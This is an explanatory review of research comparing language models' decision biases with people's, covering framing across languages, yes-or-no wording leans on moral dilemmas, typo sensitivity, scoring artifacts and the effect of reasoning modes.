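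*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated Russia more negatively in Russian and China more negatively in Chinese, so they do not simply adopt the views that a user's country might be expected to favour. But when *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated questions that set one country against another into Russian, French and Chinese, the answers differed only marginally from those in English.

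### Comparing the size and direction of the shifts

The human effect depends on which language someone learned first. For many models, the closest equivalent to a native language is English, which dominates their training text. If models resembled people, they should show smaller framing effects and less loss aversion in other languages than in English.

The lottery results don't fit that prediction well. In Chinese, GPT-4o's predictions became more risk-averse for both cities, while o1-mini's became less risk-averse for Hong Kong and slightly more risk-averse for Nanjing. But these lotteries involved no losses, so they are an imperfect test. A better test would give models both versions of the disease problem in several languages and measure how much their answers differ between versions. It would also need a version with a much worse sure option, as in the Spanish experiment, because random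 answers would also make the framing effect disappear.

The sizes of the human and model effects are harder to compare, because the human experiments measure the share of people choosing an option, while Cedro and colleagues measure prices. But at an offer of €100, Llama would usually accept an hour's wait in English and usually refuse it in Chinese. The share of people choosing an option differed between languages by 17 percentage points in the coin-flip experiment and 27 in the footbridge dilemma. It would be extraordinary for a bilingual person to accept €1 for an hour's wait in one language and refuse €1,000 in another.

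It is much less clear whether the smaller shifts lack a human counterpart. Claude's price rose from €11.09 in English to €29.99 in Dutch, and people might also ask for more money in one language than another. To find out, researchers could ask Dutch speakers who know English, and English speakers who know Dutch, for the lowest payment they would accept for an hour's wait, assigning each person to a language at random. The people and the models would all need the same information about the appointment, the currency and local wages. The models would need it in several translations, so that a guess about the user's country or one translator's wording could not explain the difference.

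## Do typos and yes-or-no rewording move models but not people?

Anyone who answers yes when asked whether they approve of a plan should answer no when asked whether they oppose it. Some language models answer no to both questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave such reversed questions to both people and models, a direct comparison that most research on these instabilities lacks. The best-known test of typos, by Tjuatja and colleagues, relied on earlier research for its evidence about people.

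### Doing nothing and answering "no"

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias toward the word "no", because answering no to a question such as "Will you intervene?" also means doing nothing.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer is lying in pain on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions, but if the driver does nothing, the deer keeps suffering in the first and is killed in the second.

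Lee and colleagues ask "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" about one version and "Will you stop your friend?" about the other. The table adds a reversed form of each question and shows how three imaginary advisers would answer.

| Situation | Question | Wants the deer put down | Always avoids acting | Always answers no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | Yes: it dies | No: it suffers | No: it suffers |
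| Friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | No: it dies | Yes: it suffers | No: it dies |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No: it dies | No: it dies | No: it dies |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes: it dies | Yes: it dies | No: it suffers |

The adviser who always answers no gives opposite advice about the same situation when the question is reworded. While the friend is waiting, answering no to "Should I euthanize the deer?" leaves it to suffer, and answering no to "Should I leave it as it is?" means it dies. The adviser who avoids acting gives the same advice under either wording and changes it only when the situation changes.

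We can express this as a number. Let y1 and y2 be the probabilities of answering yes to two opposite questions about the same situation. For anyone with a consistent view, y1 + y2 = 1, so we can define the lean toward "no" as

lean = 1 - y1 - y2.

The lean is 1 for the adviser who always answers no and 0 for the other two. An adviser who always answered yes would have a lean of -1. The lean also equals the rate of answering no to both questions minus the rate of answering yes to both.

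Lee and colleagues' two questions can't separate the biases, because "no" means doing nothing in both. Separating them also requires questions where "yes" means doing nothing.

### People and models on the same dilemmas

In their first experiment, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

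The other 13 dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, in situations such as assisted suicide. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, more often than people did. People also show this omission bias, so the result suggests that models exaggerate a human tendency.

The second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the questions so that the same course of action could be the "yes" answer or the "no" answer. Most of the models leaned toward "no", so their advice could reverse when the wording changed, but people showed no such bias. Dolan reports that the wording affected people's answers somewhat, but far less than the models'.

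A third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One was whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models again showed both biases, so unusual life-and-death stories can't fully explain them.

These results are much stronger evidence that models differ from people than a test on models alone would be. People's agreement bias usually pushes them toward "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned toward "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Their answers in German and Polish showed no clear pattern, so the bias may vary by language.

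The tendency to answer no also varies between models. In an earlier version of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o did not show it.

### The lean toward "no" in newer models

Huang took 19 of 20 dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Cheung and colleagues' human results are therefore a reasonable comparison for the newer models, although Huang tested no people and changed some of the questions.

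In the main experiment, Huang reversed the questions by changing only one verb, from "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up with three models, Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done. The table shows the models' lean toward "no" with reasoning switched off, averaged over prompts that put "yes" first and prompts that put "no" first.

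| Model | "Approve" changed to "oppose" | Whole question reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A lean of 0.85 means Sonnet 4.5 answered no to both of two opposite questions at least 85 percent of the time. Position bias increased the lean in prompts that used the order "yes or no", because both Claude models in the table also favoured the second answer, which was "no". When prompts kept that order but reversed the whole question, the lean was 0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.96 for Sonnet 4.5.

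Sampling noise can't explain leans this large. When Huang repeated the same prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time, Haiku 4.5 97.5 percent and Luna 85.6 percent. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain because the scoring program couldn't read about a fifth of its answers to the "approve" and "oppose" questions.

One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, so a person with no opinion could honestly answer no to both. But GPT-5.4 Mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and showed almost no lean. When Sonnet 4.5 had to reply with A or B, with A meaning yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half, it tended to favour the letter B but showed almost no overall lean toward the negative answer. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was avoiding the word "yes" rather than declining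 to take a position.

Luna behaved differently with letters, favouring the affirmative answer by 0.42 on the same scale. This looks more like human agreement bias, but it fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang reversed the whole question. The size and even the direction of a model's bias can therefore depend on how the experimenter reverses the question and which answers the prompt allows.

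The lean also depends on how strong the model's opinion is. Huang fitted a curve to the answers with the same form as the softmax formula. For Haiku 4.5, it implies a constant push toward "no" of about 1.1 logits. When the model is undecided, it would answer yes to either question only 25 percent of the time, giving a lean of 0.50. Its strongest opinions in this experiment were about 2 logits. With an opinion that strong, it would answer yes 71 percent of the time to the question that matched its view and 4 percent of the time to the opposite one, giving a lean of 0.25. Its most common advice reverses between the two questions only when its opinion is weaker than 1.1 logits.

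Lee and colleagues tested eight other models on 218 pairs of dilemmas like the one about the deer. "No" always meant doing nothing, so their results don't distinguish omission bias from any preference for the word itself.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
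| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

Answering by coin toss would put 25 percent in each column. Most models answered no to both questions much more often than yes to both, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model answered no to both less often.

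These rates are higher than we should expect on typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only those on which the perspectives disagreed. On average, the eight models answered no to both questions in about 30 percent of cases on these dilemmas, compared with about 17 percent on a random sample from the full collection.

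Prompting could reduce or increase the bias. When Lee and colleagues asked models to state a general moral principle before applying it to the case, the models answered no to both questions less often on average. This wasn't a complete solution, because they also answered yes to both more often. When asked for a tentative answer followed by an argument against it, the models answered no to both questions more often on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to defend an initial "no".

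*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) used a simple statistical correction to remove most of the bias from yes-or-no and other fixed-choice answers in a test of 12 open-weight models, which also improved their performance. But the correction depended heavily on the model, the set of questions and the format of the prompt, so an adjustment that works for one experiment may be wrong for another.

### Misspelled survey questions

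Tjuatja and colleagues' test of typos is older and has a weaker human comparison. They made 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. In 739 pairs, the second question included one of five changes that affect people's answers:

- It invited the respondent to agree with a statement.
- It asked about forbidding something instead of allowing it.
- It reversed the order of the options.
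- It added a "don't know" option.
- It removed the middle option from a scale.

The other 1,839 pairs tested typos. In one example, a question about whether a woman would be elected president was changed to read "A woman wilp we elected".

The researchers collected 50 answers to each question from nine models, at a temperature of 1. They counted how often the relevant option appeared before and after each change and averaged the difference over all questions of that type. Random reversals mostly cancel out in this average, so a significant result means the typos pushed answers in a consistent direction.

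No model matched people on all five changes, and typos significantly shifted every model's answers on at least some types of question. The most human-like model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 before chatbot training, but typos shifted its answers on three of the five types of question.

The lettered options may explain why misspellings favoured a particular answer. If typos made a question harder for a model to interpret, a bias towards a particular letter or position might have had more influence on its answers, shifting them in one direction. The experiment did not test this explanation.

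Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether models, like people, changed their answers less when they were confident. They measured how widely each model's 50 answers to the original question were spread across the options. In seven of the nine models, this spread had no clear relationship with how far the answers moved after one of the five human-type changes. Huang's newer models did show such a relationship, with the largest biases where they were nearly undecided, but those results are for different questions and a different form of rewording.

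The experiment's main weakness is that Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the misspelled questions to people. They relied on the research into jumbled letters, which measured reading, not survey answers. That research is an especially weak guide when a typo produces a different real word, such as "we" for "be".

Tjuatja and colleagues give an example of why such assumptions need testing. Webson and Pavlick found that models performed surprisingly well when given irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. They later tested people and found that this assumption was wrong.

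The models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, are also long out of date. The newer experiments by Huang and by Lee and colleagues tested yes-or-no wording, not typos, so they don't show whether current models are more robust to them.

### Chatbot training as a possible cause

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on examples of helpful answers, and many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

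This basic procedure doesn't require answers to be consistent between prompts. One rater might prefer a cautious "no" to the question of whether to intervene, and another might prefer a firm "no" to the question of whether to stand by. Both answers could score highly even though they contradict each other. Maier, one of the three researchers behind the moral dilemma experiments, told Dolan that people's ratings of individual answers are not enough to detect such biases.

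Cheung and colleagues' fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong biases toward inaction and toward "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. Further training therefore doesn't always produce these biases, and the likely cause is the training used to make the chatbot. The evidence comes from only one family of models.

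The base model's lack of bias also doesn't show that it had consistent views. If it answered yes half the time to every question, its bias would be 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, the same as for someone with firm, consistent opinions. Chatbot training could have introduced the bias. To find out whether it also made the advice less consistent, we would need to know how often each version gave the same advice under both wordings.

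Tjuatja and colleagues also compared base models with chatbots, using three sizes of Llama 2. The chatbots were generally less sensitive to the wording changes that affect people, but more sensitive to typos. Typos significantly affected both versions in 29 comparisons, and the chatbot showed the larger effect in 23 of them. On average, its effects were 81 percent larger.

They attribute this difference to RLHF, but the Llama 2 chatbots had also been trained on example answers. Solar, a model trained on example answers without RLHF, showed no clear effect from that training. However, its developers used different examples, so comparing it with the Llama 2 chatbots can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

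A typo may also shift a chatbot's answers more than a base model's because the chatbot is more decisive, even if it understands misspelled questions equally well. Suppose a base model chooses an answer 55 percent of the time, and a typo reverses this slight preference by lowering the figure to 45 percent. If chatbot training made the model more decisive without changing which answer it preferred, the same typo might lower the figure from 95 percent to 5. The shift would be nine times as large, although the typo reversed the model's preference in both cases.

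This may help reconcile the result with Zheng and colleagues' finding that models trained to follow instructions still performed well when familiar text was split into unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues measured how well models performed tasks, while Tjuatja and colleagues measured how much their answers to opinion questions changed. A model could recover the meaning of a damaged prompt and still change its answer to a question with no correct answer.

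Chatbot training doesn't always produce a strong lean toward "no". In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes" with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4 Mini showed almost no lean. Both are chat models, so the details of their training must affect the lean.

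## Is the instability an artifact of testing, and do reasoning models still show it?

Some apparent reversals may be scoring errors, in which a model chooses the same option under two versions of a prompt but the researcher's scoring method misreads one of the replies. Many of the models in these experiments also answered immediately. Reasoning models, which work through the problem first, might be more consistent.

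### How scoring can make a model look unstable

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring errors cause much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have found on standard tests. They gave seven models six tests, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the form of reply. One template asked the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ended with "I select:".

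Researchers often compare the logits of the answer labels instead of letting the model write a reply. This works well if the model was about to write a letter. But a model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" gives most of its probability to the word "I". If "I" gets 99 percent, the researcher is ranking the options by how the model divides the remaining 1 percent, which may be a poor guide to the letter it would eventually write. The result can also depend on whether the letter's token includes the preceding space.

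In the other method, the model writes its answer and a program compares the text with the expected answer. On a test about stories, a reply of "Fifty years" earned only half marks if the expected answer was "50 years". A template that encouraged the model to spell out numbers would therefore seem to make it worse at understanding stories.

Hua and colleagues instead had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B on the science test ARC-Challenge. Scored by logits, its accuracy ranged from 25 percent, no better than guessing, to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. Scored by the judge, it averaged 90 percent with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't span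 more than about 2 points, so the figure is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Better scoring also made model rankings more stable. In the table, 1 means every template ranked the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Test | Original scoring | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
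| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH scores barely changed because the original program already recognised different ways of writing the same answer. The standard deviation across templates fell from 14 points to 2 even for the much older Llama 2 7B, so newer models aren't the reason for the improvement.

Earlier research found the same problem with logits. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that a small Gemma model scored 30.2 percent on MMLU when graded on its first token and 50.8 percent when graded on its written answers, though a Mistral model scored about the same either way. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring was more sensitive to the prompt's format than written answers were, and exaggerated the models' bias towards particular options. Some published position and label biases may therefore be partly artifacts of first-token scoring.

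But stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. To check the judge, three students graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73 percent of the questions, but on only 52 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So on almost half of the GPQA Diamond questions, changing the template changed whether Gemma 2 got the answer right. This measure counts a question as unstable if even one of the 12 results differs, but it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

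### Do the same errors affect choices?

A preference has no correct answer, so a grader can't wrongly mark it as incorrect. A scoring program can still misidentify which option the model chose, but if the model clearly writes "yes" to one version of an offer and "no" to the other, scoring didn't cause the difference. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the prices that Cedro and colleagues found for an hour's wait, or the position bias in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. Such errors are a greater concern when researchers read preferences directly from logits, as Buchanan and Foster did with investment portfolios.

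A forced one-letter reply could also misrepresent what a model would choose in its own words. The model might have written that the options were equally good, or that the choice depended on how much the user could afford to lose. Huang's results on moral dilemmas also suggested that a single forced answer is a poor measure of a model's judgement.

Forced choices aren't always the weaker evidence, though. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared three ways to test whether models understand how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. Small models did poorly when asked directly, but the larger Gemma 4 models were much more accurate when they chose between two sentences than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. Forced choices also worked better than yes-or-no questions.

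For economic choices, researchers could collect logits, one-letter answers and free-text answers for each version of a prompt. A shift that appeared only in the logits would probably be a scoring artifact, while a shift in all three would be much harder to explain that way.

### Gambles given to models and people

Ge and colleagues gave their 20 models and 360 people choices based on the same three pairs of gambles.

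| Option | Average payoff | Alternative | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

The researchers swapped the order of the options, changed the payoffs from gains to losses, and asked models for a letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Some prompts replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered each of 324 prompts ten times at temperature 1.

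The researchers then measured three kinds of consistency. For order, let p1 and p2 be the shares of answers that choose the same gamble in each order:

order consistency = 1 - average of |p1 - p2|.

A model that always chose the first gamble listed would score 0, and one unaffected by order would score close to 1. Because the first option was always labeled A, this measure can't separate position bias from label bias. Sampling noise also lowers the score a little. With ten answers per prompt, a model that picked either gamble at random with equal probability would score only about 0.82 on average, even though order had no effect on its choices.

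For the type of explanation, the formula is the same except that it uses the gap between the highest and lowest shares across the three reply formats. For gains and losses, it is

frame consistency = 1 - average of |p(gain) - (1 - p(loss))|.

Under this formula, the choice should reverse when gains become losses. Someone who cares only about average payoffs would score 1, because they would take an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 over a certain 3,500, but would rather lose 3,500 for certain than face an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000.

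Losing 5,000 is a different outcome from winning it, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. A high score is also consistent with human-like attitudes to risk, since a person who took the certain gain and gambled on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, would score 1. Someone who took the certain option both times would score 0.

The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by order and highly consistent between gains and losses. Their choices also varied little with the type of explanation. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were much less consistent on all three measures. People were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational models on order and on gains and losses. Ge and colleagues did not ask people for every type of explanation, so the comparison with people on that measure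 is incomplete.

Individual people may be less steady than the human scores suggest. Ge and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into a single distribution, so reversals in opposite directions could cancel out, and a group split evenly between the two gambles in every version would score 1 on both measures. People's choices were less one-sided than the models', and when they chose between losses with stated odds, the pattern was close to random. This complicates the comparison between people and conversational models. It doesn't explain the reasoning models' scores, because those models usually gave the same answer every time and order still didn't affect their choices.

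Chandramouli and Gernand provide a better human comparison for framing itself, because their two wordings described the same outcomes. Among 198 students, decisions made after reading at most one card of extra information differed by 19 percentage points between the gain and loss versions. All six models showed a larger gap when they had no cards. However, the students always answered the gain scenarios first, so question order may have affected their answers.

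### Why reasoning might help

A reasoning model can calculate the average payoffs before it answers. For a model that answers immediately, a 33 percent chance of 100 and a 34 percent chance of 96 may be nearly tied, so a slight bias towards the first option could decide the answer. Once a model has written that the first average, 33, is greater than the second, 32.64, it can base its answer on that comparison, which doesn't depend on the order of the options.

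Ge and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared conversational and reasoning versions of several open-weight models and found that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the two groups. Size mattered too, but a reasoning version of Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters resembled both people and a payoff-maximiser more closely than the conversational Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

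Asking a conversational model to show its working wasn't a substitute for this training. One-sentence explanations brought most models' choices closer to the higher average payoff, but choices were often worse with mathematical explanations than with one-sentence ones. Buchanan and Foster also found that written reasoning did not reliably reduce position bias in small models choosing between portfolios. The table shows their estimates, where 0 means no position bias and the sign shows the direction of the bias.

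| Model | Immediate answer | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | -1.14 |

The models also generally chose less randomly when they wrote an explanation first. This may account for some of the increases, but it can't explain why Qwen's bias changed direction.

The benefits of reasoning also depended on how clearly the problem was stated. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of past payoffs, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still mostly chose the option with the higher average, but the smaller open-weight reasoning models did so much less often. The lists contained random samples, so part of that change may have occurred because the models received different information.

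### Steadier but less human-like

The reasoning models were closer to people in how little they responded to order, but their choices overall were less like people's. Ge and colleagues measured similarity by correlating how often two choosers picked the same gamble across all the versions. Correlations with an imaginary chooser who always took the higher average payoff were 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people, and the highest was for Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model.

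The reasoning models look unlike people partly because of which gambles the researchers chose. The gambles emphasised situations where people depart from the payoff-maximising rule, so people's choices correlated only weakly with it (0.14). A model that follows the rule almost perfectly can resemble people only about as much as the rule does. The same models would look more human-like on gambles where people usually choose the option with the higher average payoff.

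Even so, neither group of models resembled people in both sensitivity to order and attitudes to risk. The reasoning models mostly ignored order, as people did, but didn't share people's attitudes to risk. The conversational models made slightly more human-like choices but were much more sensitive to order than people were.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off. With thinking switched on, models more often obeyed basic rules of rational choice, such as transitivity. A small Qwen 3 model accepted gambles almost exactly when the average payoff favoured doing so and showed little aversion to losses. It also reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. But thinking also made the models respond more strongly to emotional language in the prompt.

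### Order effects in reasoning models

Results from other tasks are mixed on whether reasoning reduces position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro on questions whose answers were in one of several documents. The position of that document affected performance less when the models reasoned. However, the models were finding information rather than choosing between options.

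In *Tampered ML* (2026), models judged pairs of machine-learning research proposals, one of which contained a deliberately inserted flaw. They often picked the sound proposal in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects even though it reasoned first. When Opus 4.6 picked the sound proposal in only one order, it had identified the flaw in 92 percent of its correct answers, so it wasn't simply guessing. Several models also reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. Order can therefore affect the reasoning as well as the final choice.

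### Wording effects in newer models

The clearest evidence that reasoning doesn't remove framing effects comes from advice about risky decisions. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The model could answer yes, no or uncertain.

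On average, the answer differed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate was 33.4 percent for GPT-5 and 32.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, compared with 29.2 percent for the conversational GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate, at 22.8 percent. In a follow-up with three models, answers disagreed 7 percent of the time across repeats of the same prompt and 34 percent of the time between the two versions, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference.

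This result depends heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. Only 0.6 percent of the comparisons flipped directly between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. If the models had been limited to yes or no, some of these changes might have looked like complete reversals and others disappeared.

Stating both probabilities reduced the disagreement to 6.7 percent, but it also made the gain and loss versions identical, so the remaining disagreement is sampling noise. The fix is useful for developers and doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities was a fairer test, and it reduced disagreement only to 22.8 percent.

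The results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady models in Ge and colleagues' experiment, can be much less steady on a different task. They don't identify an instability that people lack, because people also show framing effects and nobody tested people on these scenarios. The scenarios gave a probability of success but didn't say how much the user could gain or lose, so the model couldn't calculate an average payoff.

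Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, likewise found no benefit from reasoning when models made management decisions. Seven models answered 30 scenarios on 7-point or 11-point scales, with and without a change designed to trigger one of six biases, including framing. Kraishan measured how far the change moved the average answer, as a fraction of the scale. Across all six biases, reasoning models shifted by 0.03 more than similar models without reasoning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.07. GPT-5.1, another of Ge and colleagues' steady models, shifted by 0.30 with reasoning, which is three steps on an 11-point scale, and by 0.24 without.

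GPT-5.1 did not improve when Kraishan raised the limit on reasoning tokens, but it used only about 117 per answer whatever the limit, so more reasoning might have helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up to 620 on average and did not improve either. Kraishan also cites Knipper and colleagues, who found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases.

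In Kraishan's framing scenarios, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from that expected of people. This would be an unusually clear difference from human behaviour, but Kraishan used only five scenarios and did not test people on them.

Some apparent wording effects may be reasonable responses to a change in the instructions. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) asked three models to choose and rank 20 genes from a table. Each model gave nearly identical lists when the prompt stayed the same. When the wording changed slightly, the results imply that GPT-5.2 kept about 17 of the 20 genes, Gemini 3 kept 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept all 20. But one wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size, so Gemini may have been following a different instruction. Claude's consistency was not a sign of accuracy either, because in a related task it repeatedly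 listed 20 genes that weren't in the table.

Careful paraphrases have produced much smaller effects. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings of at least nine scenarios, with thinking on or off. Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 were each consistent on all ten without thinking and on nine with it. Ten scenarios are too few to detect a small benefit or harm from reasoning, and Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens per answer on average. The experiment also predates the leading models of late 2026.

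*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a larger set of 262 paraphrased prompts. One asked whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting in from the rain first. The researchers excluded any paraphrase that either of two judges thought changed the original's meaning or constraints. Across four models, they found no reliable change in how often the models put the subject in apparent need of protection first. This is good evidence that ordinary rewording doesn't push these choices in a consistent direction, though reversals on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

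## Does the instability undercut the claim of human-like bounded rationality?

Some researchers who call a model's framing effects human-like mean only that the model chooses as people do. Others mean that similar limits produce the errors in both. The argument against this second claim has four steps:

1. A system has human-like bounded rationality if it makes errors similar to people's because of similar limits on attention, memory or computation.
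2. A system with similar limits would be steady where people are steady.
3. Language models are not steady in all of those places.
4. So a framing effect that matches people's does not show that a model shares the mechanism behind it.

The evidence for the third step is uneven. Researchers have tested people as well as models on a few changes, such as reversing a yes-or-no question or restating the prices in a budget, and found people steadier. Nobody has tested whether a doubled space affects people's choices. The step also doesn't hold for every model, since the order of two gambles affected the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested about as little as it affected people.

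A calculation with invented numbers shows why a framing effect that matches the human one proves so little. Suppose a model is equally likely to share our limits or to imitate human writing, and that we would expect a framing effect with 90 percent probability if it shares our limits and 80 percent if it imitates. Finding the effect raises the probability of shared limits only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the model also reverses its advice when a question is turned around, which we think is 10 percent likely under shared limits and 50 percent likely under imitation. The probability of shared limits falls to 18 percent. Whatever the real numbers are, a result that both explanations predict about equally well is weak evidence for either.

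### The case for human-like models

Defenders can point out that models' errors are not random. Bini and colleagues gave models 16 classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. One of them is the pair of gambles in which a person has just received $1,000 or $2,000. Of the four ways to answer the pair, one fits expected utility theory, one is the usual human pattern, and two are neither, so a model that chose at random would give one of those two half the time. Yet GPT-4 gave answers that were neither on only one of the 16 questions. The table shows how the four largest models did.

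| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Human-like preferences also became more common as models improved. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. All these models are now old.

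If limited computation caused errors in both preferences and beliefs, larger models should make fewer of both. Instead, larger models made fewer errors of belief but showed human-like preferences more often, which is a problem for the claim that models and people share the same limits. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computation help models find the right answers to belief questions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes their preferences more like people's. A defender of the claim could reply that disliking risk or loss is a taste, which more computation wouldn't remove, but in that case it isn't evidence of limited computation.

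Other work finds a similar mixture. INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a publisher's summary of experiments on ChatGPT, reports human-like biases in about half of the tests. ChatGPT was overconfident, for example, but did not commit the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. *CogBias* (2026) cites two earlier papers that found framing effects comparable to people's, sometimes stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred doing nothing even more strongly than people do. A stronger bias is compatible with a shared mechanism, because the same limit can be tighter in models than in people. A bias that people lack, such as the models' lean toward "no", is harder to explain that way.

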